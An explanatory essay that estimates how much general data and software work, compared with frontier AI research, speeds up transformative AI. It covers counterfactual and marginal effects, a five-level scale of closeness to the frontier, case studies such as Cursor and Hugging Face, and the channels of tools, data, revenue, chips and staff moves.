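# General information-processing work and frontier AI work: estimating how much each speeds up advanced AI

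## The question and the terms it needs

General information-processing work is work on storing, moving, analysing or learning from data for some purpose other than improving the most capable AI models. It covers commercial databases, data pipelines, machine learning tools and ordinary AI applications. Frontier AI work aims to make the most capable general AI models more capable. Both may bring forward the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. How much each does so matters to people who worry about advanced AI and either write software for a living or invest in software firms.

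Suppose two engineers of equal skill each work for a year, one making a commercial database answer queries faster and the other making model training more efficient at a frontier AI company. How much does each change the date on which transformative AI arrives? The frontier engineer probably changes it more, but it is much harder to say whether the gap is tenfold or ten-thousandfold, and whether the database engineer's effect is still large enough to matter when choosing a job.

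Many of these people want the date to be later because they think safety research and public institutions need more time than the present pace allows. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), argues that most jobs at such companies speed up progress and so leave everyone less time to reduce the risks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an employee of the AI company Anthropic, also assumes that safety progress takes time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Others dispute the case for delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people now alive would often do better to accept a high risk than to wait, and the forum post *Why I reject the longtermist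 argument against accelerating* rejects the argument for delay that appeals to the distant future. Extra time helps only if safety research uses it to reduce the risks, and nobody has measured how well it does so, as the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the process that sets them. During training, a language model, for instance, predicts the next word of a text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more likely. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text.

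Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. It comes from specialised chips, which need data centres and electricity. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the frontier engineer makes training one per cent more efficient, her company gains the equivalent of one per cent more compute for training. At the rate Gan cites, compute grows by that much in two or three days.

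There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects the rival definitions. Some compare a model with the most advanced ones of the day, some add that it could pose severe risks to public safety, and governments use thresholds of training compute. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", where general-purpose means able to perform a variety of tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) narrows this to general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Comparing a model with its contemporaries best suits a question about dates, because the leading models are the most likely to become transformative first. Under this kind of definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as the best model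 of 2023 has.

Writers also differ about which milestone they mean. Some mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Others mean superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. These milestones may be years apart, or only months. An estimate of how far an action moves the date of AGI applies to transformative AI only if the action moves both dates by about the same amount.

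### Counterfactual, marginal and expected effects

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens if someone takes it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the frontier engineer finds a way to cut the cost of training by one per cent. Her contribution is the same whether or not someone else would have found it, but her counterfactual effect is not. If nobody else would ever have found it, her effect is the whole saving for as long as anyone trains models that way. If a colleague would have found it six months later, her effect is the saving over those six months.

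Work that others would have done anyway can still have an effect. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, lists the inference that such work has no effect among the dangerous arguments for advancing AI. A participant in the forum discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post about training language models on human judgements of their answers, says that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anything has is to get something done sooner.

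Marginal and average effects differ in a similar way. The average effect of a group is its total effect divided by its number of members, while the marginal effect is what one more member adds. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who argued that one extra person speeds up AI very little. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. That is an increase in headcount, and it equals the increase in progress only if progress rises in exact proportion to headcount. It may not, since researchers compete for the same chips and pursue the same ideas. The estimate also treats all 6,000 people as contributing equally, so it can't be used to compare a database engineer with a frontier engineer.

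Elasticity supplies the missing step. It is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. In Gan's model of a frontier company, the speed of research depends on research compute raised to a power, and that power is the elasticity:

research speed = productivity × (research compute)^ε

With ε at one half, four times the compute doubles the speed, and one per cent more compute adds about half a per cent. If the same elasticity held for people, then adding one researcher to 6,000 would raise the speed of progress by about 1/12,000. This is half of the average share, and the agreement with ε is no accident. For small changes, elasticity is the marginal effect divided by the average effect:

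ε = (change in progress ÷ change in headcount) ÷ (progress ÷ headcount)

Using one person's average share as their marginal effect implicitly assumes an elasticity of one. Gan's figure of one half is an illustration for compute, and the true elasticity for people could be lower or higher.

The last of these terms is expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the database engineer's work has one chance in a thousand of giving some frontier company a tool that saves it ten days, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected date shift is a hundredth of a day, or about 14 minutes. Nobody will observe a 14-minute shift, because the actual shift is either zero or ten days. Most of the very small numbers in this subject are averages like this.

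### The four links of the estimate

An estimate of what either engineer does to the world passes through four quantities:

1. The *contribution to frontier progress* is the part of the progress of the most capable models that comes from the engineer's work, directly or by way of tools, money or ideas that reach a frontier company.
2. The *net share* is the fraction of that contribution that remains after others adjust to it. It runs from 0, if someone else would have supplied all of it, to 1, if nobody would have supplied any.
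3. The *date shift* is how much sooner or later transformative AI arrives as a result.
4. The *value of a day* is how much better or worse the world is if transformative AI arrives one day earlier.

Multiplying the contribution by the net share gives the progress that would not otherwise have happened. Converting that progress into a date shift, then multiplying the shift by the value of a day, gives the effect.

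In an example with invented figures, the frontier engineer contributes one ten-thousandth of a year's frontier progress, and the database engineer contributes a hundredth of that. Both have a net share of 0.3. A further, crude simplification is that a given fraction of a year's progress saves the same fraction of a year.

| | Frontier engineer | Database engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, as a fraction of a year's frontier progress | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
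| Net share | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Progress that would not otherwise have happened | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000,000 |
| Date shift | about 16 minutes sooner | about 9 seconds sooner |

Whether nine seconds matters depends on the value of a day. Suppose, for illustration, that each year by which transformative AI comes sooner adds one percentage point to the chance that it kills everyone. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths for a year's shift, which is about 220,000 for a day's and two or three for a second's. The database engineer's nine seconds would then correspond to about 24 expected deaths, and the frontier engineer's 16 minutes to about 2,400.

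Bostrom gives a figure that supports the opposite conclusion. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of those deaths. If it prevented them all, each second of delay would mean two more deaths, and both engineers would save lives by hurrying. The two estimates are about the same size with opposite signs. The similar size is a coincidence, since the percentage point was invented, but the example shows that changing the last link can reverse the conclusion even when the other three stay the same.

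Because the links multiply, an error in any one of them carries through in full to the result. If the contribution is estimated ten times too high, the effect will be ten times too high even if the other links are right. If the net share is zero, the effect is zero. If each of the four links could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of 81 at worst. If the errors are independent, a factor of about nine is more typical, because some of them will partly cancel.

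A comparison between the two engineers is more reliable than an estimate for either one. A day of speedup has the same value whichever engineer causes it, so that value cancels out of the ratio between them. The conversion from progress into dates also cancels if a unit of progress from a database shifts the date as much as a unit from a training run. That leaves the contribution and the net share, which are some help in choosing between the two jobs, but judging whether the database job does serious harm requires all four terms.

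### The kind of evidence available

Most of the literature consists of forum posts, notes of conversations and career guides. One of the few direct comparisons comes from a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, who estimates that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. He says he "randomly guessed" the figure and has "huge uncertainty about that number". According to notes that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published as *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), Christiano, a researcher who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought faster progress might leave society less prepared, but was highly uncertain whether it raised or lowered existential risk overall. 80,000 Hours has more evidence than most of these sources, having drawn on three surveys of people it regards as experts,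 but still warns that many of the considerations remain highly debated.

Economists have written with more rigour, but for other purposes. Gan models a whole company, rather than individual engineers, under a regulator who wants to limit both delay and the monthly risk of catastrophe. Bostrom works out when humanity should launch superintelligence, counting only people who are already alive. Such work supplies equations for single links of the chain and a way to check whether an informal guess is coherent, but it seldom supplies measured values for the equations. Gan, for example, takes the numbers in his main scenario from the judgements of the AI Futures Project.

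## What separates general work from frontier work

Most jobs are harder to classify as general or frontier work than those of the database engineer and the frontier engineer. Some people maintain open-source libraries that both students and frontier companies use, and others build applications on models rented from a frontier company. A scale of five kinds of work, ordered by how close each is to training the most capable models, places these people better than a two-way split.

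| Kind of work | Definition | Example of a job |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data processing | Storing, moving or analysing data for purposes other than AI development, sometimes with specialised models that do one task | Making a commercial database answer queries faster |
| Applications of existing models | Building products on models that already exist | Building an assistant that drafts replies to insurance claims |
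| General machine learning tools | Making software or services that help many kinds of user to train, adapt or run models | Maintaining a library that feeds data to models during training |
| Frontier inputs | Making chips, data centres, training data or training environments mainly for frontier developers | Writing simulated office tasks for a frontier company's models to practise on |
| Frontier research and engineering | Designing, training and improving the most capable models | Making a large training run more efficient |

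Training environments are probably the least familiar of these products. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or a software project, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores each attempt. The developer then trains the model to do more of what scored well.

Ordinary data processing, applications and general tools are general work. Frontier inputs count as frontier work because their makers design them for the most capable models, but they need a separate row. A supplier affects the frontier only if a frontier developer buys from it, and the developer might otherwise have bought from a rival.

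The order shows closeness, not size of effect. A very successful application may bring in so much revenue for the frontier company whose model it uses that the application matters more than a researcher whose experiments all fail. Jobs within one firm can also belong in different rows. A chip maker employs both chip designers and payroll staff, but only the designers' output goes into a data centre.

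### Four tests for placing a job or a firm

The most direct test is who uses the output. If researchers at a frontier company train their models with a piece of software, the programmer who wrote it contributed something to those models, even if she didn't intend to. It can be hard to find out who uses a piece of software, because a firm that gives its software away may not know who runs it, and frontier companies seldom publish full lists of their tools.

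The share of sales that goes to frontier developers is easier to find out, at least for an employee. A firm that earns nearly all its money from them will build what they ask for, and a new recruit will probably work on that. However, the share doesn't measure how much the firm sells them. Suppose a database company sells $10 billion a year, 2 per cent of it to frontier developers, while a start-up sells them its entire output of $20 million in training environments. The database company sells them ten times as much, despite its much smaller share. Sales can also pass through intermediaries. If a chip maker sells to a cloud company that rents the chips to a frontier developer, the chip maker's accounts show only the cloud company.

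One way to judge how easily frontier developers could replace a firm's product is to imagine that the firm closes tomorrow. Its frontier customers would lose very little if they could move to a rival within a week, but the closure might delay their training for months if no other firm makes the product. Ease of substitution partly determines the net share, but it concerns only the products on the market today and leaves out who else would have taken the job or founded the firm.

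The last test is whether the firm publishes its results. Anyone can use published code and methods, including frontier developers, so publication brings general work closer to frontier work. Keeping results private is reassuring only if the firm is not a frontier developer itself. A frontier developer can put an unpublished discovery straight into its next model, and publishing it would let competitors use it too.

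These tests often conflict because they measure different things. Use shows whether the work contributes to frontier progress. Substitution affects how much of that contribution would remain if others adjusted. The share of sales helps predict what the firm will work on next year, and publication determines how far the results can spread. When the tests conflict, it makes sense to classify the job by who uses its output and use the other tests to adjust the estimate. If the use is mixed, the job can be divided. For a library maintainer who spends one day a week on features that only frontier developers need, one-fifth of the work counts as frontier inputs and four-fifths as general tools.

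### Hard cases

PyTorch, which began at Facebook, and JAX, which began at Google, are open-source frameworks for machine learning. A programmer writes a model as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. The framework runs those operations on specialised chips and calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error. A training program uses those calculations to adjust the parameters. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX, which university students also use for coursework.

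A free framework is nowhere near the frontier by the sales test, since nobody buys it, but it is very close by the tests of use and publication. The substitution test gives a mixed result. A frontier company would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to another framework, but it wouldn't have to move even if all the maintainers resigned, because it could keep its copy of the code and pay its own programmers to maintain it. It would lose only the improvements that outsiders would have made. The framework as a whole is therefore a general tool, though some tasks within it are frontier work. Writing clearer error messages helps everyone from students upwards, while making it possible to divide one training run among tens of thousands of chips is a frontier input, since hardly anyone outside the frontier companies has that many.

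A data-labelling firm can move along the scale while its engineers write much the same code. Labelling means adding the answers a model should learn to give to the data. For a car maker, workers draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs. For an AI laboratory, they might write and grade solutions to physics problems. Suppose a firm sells $90 million of labels to car makers and $10 million to frontier developers. Three years later, it sells $80 million to car makers and $120 million to frontier developers. The engineer who maintains its task-assignment software has moved from ordinary data processing towards frontier inputs.

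Frontier developers now account for 60 per cent of this firm's sales, but they account for all of its growth, since the car business shrank. If the firm hires another engineer to keep up with that growth, almost everything she adds will go to frontier developers. For someone deciding whether to join, the source of new sales is therefore a better guide than the source of existing ones.

Machine learning at a trading firm looks remote from frontier work by nearly every test. Its researchers train models on prices and company reports, and no frontier developer relies on their work. Only the firm uses the results, which it guards closely because a published strategy soon stops making money. This is ordinary data processing, even when the mathematics is as hard as anything at a frontier company. But the tests cover only the firm's current work, and a trading firm may own many chips and employ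 people who know how to train models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of large language models, grew out of the trading firm High-Flyer in 2023. Staff who had joined High-Flyer to predict share prices were then working alongside a frontier, or at least near-frontier, project.

In the next case, an engineer has a method for learning from very little data. She uses it to train a small model that recognises hand movements from a wristband, so that people can track how much they eat. She has no frontier customers and has told nobody how the method works. Judged by its use, sales and publication, her work is ordinary data processing. But if the method also worked for large models, frontier developers might have no substitute for it.

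She can't easily find out whether it would. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and a full-scale trial would need a frontier company's compute. If engineers at large technology firms show no interest when she describes it, that is only weak evidence against its value to them, because they must hear many such claims and can't test them all. Here it is more useful to classify each thing she does than her job as a whole. Training the wristband model is general work as long as the method stays private. Publishing the method, or taking it to a frontier company, would be a separate act with a small chance of a large effect on the frontier, and she can make that decision without changing jobs.

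Product engineering inside a frontier company raises the opposite difficulty, since the work may not be frontier work even though the employer is a frontier developer. Staff at such a company choose research questions and run experiments, maintain the software for training, collect and clean data, test models for dangerous behaviour, build products, and obtain chips and electricity. An engineer who improves the billing page of a chatbot does much the same work as an engineer at any application company. The sales test doesn't help in her case, because her employer is itself the frontier developer.

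She can still classify her work by asking who uses the output of each task, even though her job title is the same for all of them. The billing page is application work because customers use it, although the money they pay may go towards the next model. If she builds the button customers use to rate the chatbot's answers, and her colleagues train the next model on those ratings, she is collecting training data for a frontier model.

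### Firms that move after someone joins

Two purchases announced in 2026 show how much a firm's place between general and frontier work can depend on what happens after an employee signs the contract. One involved an application and the other a general tool, and their results have differed so far.

Cursor, a coding assistant that the start-up Anysphere launched in 2023, helps programmers write and correct code. It relied heavily on partnerships with larger AI companies for the foundations of its technology, according to the Associated Press in *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Someone who joined Anysphere in 2023 to improve Cursor was building an application of existing models.

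In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, "to accelerate our model training efforts". By June its employees had been working on a joint model in SpaceXAI's offices for weeks, The Decoder reported in *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July, and the $60 billion purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg in *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cursor's work therefore changed about four months before the sale closed, and an employee who waited for the sale before asking whether her firm still made applications would have missed the change.

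Whether Cursor's staff now do frontier work depends partly on whether Grok is a frontier model. SpaceX bought the firm to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, which suggests that Grok was behind them there, but Grok may still qualify if the definition includes models near the state of the art. The answer also depends on each employee's job. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build and released a rewritten interface that it says is three times as responsive. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Engadget, 2026) adds that the terminal version supports models from Anthropic and Google. The engineers who rewrote the interface still work on an application, while those who train models on SpaceX's chips have moved to frontier engineering, or close to it.

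OpenAI's reaction to the purchase shows why ownership can matter even when the software stays the same. On 28 August it said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. The violation was distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). A coding assistant passes a great deal of such output to its users. An owner that develops its own models could train them on that output, which an ordinary application company has less reason to do. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its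 models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since agreed to keep its models in the product, with stronger protections on the use of their output, under an agreement it announced on 2 December.

The dispute also produced a rare figure on substitution. Engadget reported that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI served 5 per cent of the tool's customers. If so, Cursor could have managed without OpenAI fairly easily. But Truell gave the figure while negotiating with OpenAI, when he had a reason to make the dependence look small, and in June The Decoder had described OpenAI and Anthropic as the main suppliers of Cursor's models. Even if it is accurate, the figure measures how much Cursor needed OpenAI. Placing Cursor on the scale would require an estimate of how much frontier developers needed Cursor, and nobody has published one.

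Anysphere's shareholders were due to receive SpaceX shares in payment, so people who had backed an application company would own part of a company that trains large models.

Hugging Face is a clear example of a general tool. Developers use its website to share models and datasets, and its software to work with them. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), put the platform's users at more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies. Only a tiny fraction of those companies can be frontier developers.

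Nvidia has not completed its purchase of Hugging Face. On 4 December, the deal still needed clearance from regulators, and Nvidia expected to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

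A change of owner does not by itself turn general work into frontier work, so the sale of Hugging Face, if it goes through, would not be enough to reclassify the platform. Huang promises that it will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. If Nvidia keeps that promise, the same people will use the same tools, and by the test of use the platform will remain a general tool. Its owner, however, will be a company whose chips are a frontier input. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, connects the purchase with Nvidia's wish for greater demand for its hardware. An engineer who makes open models easier to run may therefore increase chip sales, but she may have done so before the announcement too, since many of the platform's users presumably already ran their models on Nvidia's chips. Cursor's staff began to train models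 with SpaceX, and nothing comparable has yet happened at Hugging Face.

An employee could hardly have predicted the sale from what the firm's leader had said. Paul Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before the sale and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Huang says Delangue then approached him. A founder's stated principles are some evidence of where a firm is heading, but here they did not rule out a sale to the largest company in the business.

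### The objection that every advance in computing would count

People who worry about AI often call work that makes AI more capable "capabilities work", to distinguish it from work that makes AI safer. Some apply the label very widely. For example, a critic might tell an engineer who is building a tool to automate one part of programming that she is bringing forward a dangerous technology, because the tool will help programmers and some programmers build AI.

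She can reply that this argument proves too much. People have used computers to design better computers for decades. Chip makers once cut the pattern for each transistor by hand from sheets of red film, until engineers such as Carver Mead saw that computers could do it. That change surely did more for AI than her tool will, and so did compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. If helping programmers is enough to make a project capabilities work, nearly every improvement in computing since the 1950s was capabilities work, and the label gives her no reason to stop this project rather than any other.

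The reply is right that a category containing everything can't help anyone choose between two jobs. But her tool may still have an effect, and such effects may differ in size. Almost every firm uses some electricity, and it is still useful to know which ones use a lot, as aluminium smelters do.

To answer the objection, a boundary must leave most computing work outside, for a reason an outsider can check. The critic must name a particular output, say which frontier developers use it and for what, and say roughly what they would lose without it. For example, the critic might claim that engineers at two frontier companies write their training software with a certain tool and would need an extra week for each training run without it. The engineer can dispute this by asking those companies or by pointing to a rival tool. Saying only that the tool helps programmers is not enough. If nobody can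 supply a specific claim of this kind, it is reasonable to treat the project as general work with a small expected effect. The boundary must also allow for change, because a claim that was false when the engineer took the job may be true two years later.

Closeness to the frontier is a matter of degree, so where to draw the line is partly a matter of convenience. For a person choosing a job, an estimate of the size of the effect is more useful than the label. Even so, one worry behind the very wide use of "capabilities work" still holds despite the objection: general work as a whole could considerably affect when transformative AI arrives, even if no single general job does. In the earlier example with invented figures, the database engineer brought transformative AI nine seconds closer. If a million engineers each did the same and their effects simply added up, together they would bring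 it about 104 days closer.

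## How general work speeds up or slows down frontier AI

General work as a whole can change the date of transformative AI only by affecting the few companies that train the most capable models. Its effects can reach them through shared tools, data, customers' money, the market for chips, and people who change jobs. But general work also uses staff, chips, electricity and money that frontier developers want, which slows them down. The database engineer may both speed up and slow down a frontier company, because her faster queries save it some time, but while she writes them she isn't working for it.

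### Shared tools

A programmer writes a tool for her own purposes and then publishes or sells it. If staff at a frontier company adopt it, they may spend fewer hours on some chore, or waste less compute on each training run, and use the time or compute they save to run more experiments. The tool makes no difference if they never adopt it or if the chore wasn't slowing their work.

Kubernetes is a clear case of general software being adopted for frontier AI work. Google released it in 2014 to start, stop and move programs across many machines, and ordinary businesses use it to run websites and databases. In *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), OpenAI described using it on a cluster of 7,500 machines that supported large models such as GPT-3. Without it, OpenAI would have had to write or adopt something else, and nobody knows how much time that would have taken.

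Small projects can also produce methods that large developers use. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. One of its contributions was Muon, an optimiser, which is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Chinese developers later used Muon to train the far larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

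Most individual improvements of this kind seem to be small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without several widely used changes, including newer optimisers. Most changes cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of less than two. Together, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

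But compute savings don't fully measure a tool's value. FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, speeds up training by moving less data between different kinds of memory on a chip. This saves time and energy but leaves the amount of arithmetic about the same. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that much of the research on model design mattered because it made it possible to use larger amounts of compute. For example, a tool that keeps a training run from crashing on 100,000 chips might show no gain on eight chips.

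### Data and methods for handling it

People write or record material that frontier developers can train on, and engineers devise ways to collect it, remove duplicates and filter out junk. Better data lets developers train a more capable model with the same compute. This matters for general work because much of that work is collecting and cleaning data.

Researchers usually call any fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance "algorithmic progress", whether or not it comes from an algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of its speed, which imply that the compute required halves every six to eight months. These estimates don't show how much of the progress comes from better data.

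Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and others, who found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could reconstruct a gain of about 3,360 times:

- The change from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers, which process a whole passage together, gave a factor of 352.
- A better division of compute between larger models and more text gave 3.7.
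- The other innovations they counted gave 2.6.

The first two gains grow with scale, so their sizes at 2023 levels of compute are extrapolated from models of at most 29 million parameters. The remaining 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, among other things. The paper did not test datasets, but it draws on other work to estimate that better data gives at most about a threefold gain, a figure it calls highly uncertain.

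Patel and Han tested datasets as well as models. They took one public model recipe and one public text dataset from each of seven stages between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12 times as much compute, and the improvement in models was worth 3.7 times as much. If these gains were independent, improving both would be worth 44 times as much compute. It was worth only roughly 15 times as much over the six years, or about 1.57 times a year, so the savings from better data and better models evidently overlapped.

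Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text. That score depends on which text it has to predict, so it is a poor way to compare datasets. Patel and Han's benchmarks can detect the benefit of better data, but a filter that favours clean, informative prose may also happen to select text that helps with multiple-choice questions. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same point about two models. Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, while Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes them.

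The effect persists in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's training runs, which used models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With the training budget fixed, average scores on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset. That difference is larger than the gain from the paper's own change to the model's design. Those runs used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest, but far less than a frontier run. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less at the frontier because a very large model can absorb mediocre text that a small one lacks the capacity for.

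At the frontier, scale may matter more than data or design. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes more than the entire 54-point rise in knowledge test scores between the largest Llama 2 model and GPT-4.5 to scaling alone. It finds that firms' private methods and methods shared across the field contributed about equally to shrinking the smallest model that can reach a given score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that most software progress might come from better data, but notes that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten.

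General work supplied much of the raw material for training data. The 2019 collection in Patel and Han's experiment contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, and its 2025 successor contained pages selected from scrapes of the whole web. The people who wrote or voted for these pages were not trying to advance AI. By contrast, a retailer's sales records almost never reach a frontier developer, and speeding up queries on them adds nothing to anyone's training data.

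This may change as developers run short of good public text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of up to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text. The larger the model, the less this extra compute made up for missing data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Poor coverage means that the data doesn't show a skill at all. Ordinary firms have records that could improve coverage, such as those showing step by step how an analyst builds a financial model. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce records of this kind.

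### Customers who pay for larger models

When application firms pay to use a frontier developer's model, the developer spends part of that money on running the model and can spend the rest on research and training. Growing sales also help the developer raise money from investors, who expect future revenue. ChatGPT, an application of an existing model, drew in money this way.

In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources as saying that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Annualised figures project recent sales over a whole year, so neither company has yet earned that much in twelve months. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about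 $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77 per cent from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of this pays for data centres and chips, but not all of it is for AI.

Nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue depends on applications, counting their own products, because few people pay for a model they have no use for. Perhaps a quarter to a half depends on applications that other firms build, though this range is a guess. OpenAI sells many ChatGPT subscriptions directly to users, while Anthropic relies more on businesses and programmers.

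Capital spending depends less on current AI sales. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic spent all their revenue on data centres, they would cover less than a fifth of the four large companies' planned spending. Those companies fund most of that spending from advertising, online retail, business software and cloud hosting, or by borrowing against future profits. Ordinary data processing therefore also helps to finance frontier AI. When a database firm pays Amazon to host its product, some of the profit may go into chips that Anthropic later rents.

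In an example with invented figures, an application firm with ten staff pays a frontier developer $1 million a year, and half of this is left after the cost of running the model. If the developer spends $30 billion a year on research and training, the firm adds one part in 60,000 to that budget, or one part in 600,000 per staff member. With an elasticity of one half, each staff member adds about one part in 1.2 million to the developer's progress. This is close to the database engineer's contribution in the earlier example, but if the firm paid a hundred times as much with the same staff, each of them would contribute more than the frontier engineer.

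### A larger market for chips and data centres

Chip companies spend a great deal on designing a chip and equipping a factory before they sell any. Every customer helps to recover that cost, including those who don't use the chips for machine learning. Sales in a larger market pay for better designs and more factories, so AI developers can buy faster chips for less.

Video games are the best-known example. To draw a moving scene, a computer must calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, with much the same arithmetic for each. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many of these calculations at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of repeating simple arithmetic over large arrays of numbers, so GPUs suit it well.

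At first, researchers who wanted to use GPUs for other purposes had to disguise their calculations as graphics. Nvidia made such uses much easier in 2007 with CUDA, which let programmers write ordinary programs for its chips. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a GPU could train some networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary two-core processor.

The result that persuaded the field came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network, now called AlexNet, to sort photographs into a thousand categories. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images. Training took five or six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet competition, the network's five best guesses did not include the right answer for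 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

Gamers had paid for most of the development of those cards, and they went on paying for years. In the year to January 2017, Nvidia sold about $4.1 billion of gaming products and $0.8 billion to data centres. If games had never needed such chips, somebody would probably have built them for science or AI, but perhaps years later. General demand can therefore matter enormously when frontier AI work is still too small to pay for its own hardware.

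That condition no longer holds. In the quarter to July 2026, data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96 billion revenue, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Other AI chips also sell in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts third-quarter shipments of the TPU chips that Broadcom supplies to Google at about 800,000, equal in computing power to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s and twice the previous quarter's total. A new video game now has almost no effect on whether Nvidia designs its next AI chip, but applications of large models still have one, because every answer they give runs on such chips.

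### People who later move

An engineer doing general work can learn skills that frontier companies need, such as keeping thousands of machines running together, and then move to one of those companies. General work can also bring people into the field, for instance when a student builds a small application and decides to study machine learning.

Greg Brockman was chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company, before he helped found OpenAI in 2015. The staff of High-Flyer and Cursor came close to the frontier without changing employers. These cases show that people can move from general work into frontier AI work, but not what fraction of database engineers do, since people who stay in ordinary jobs attract little attention.

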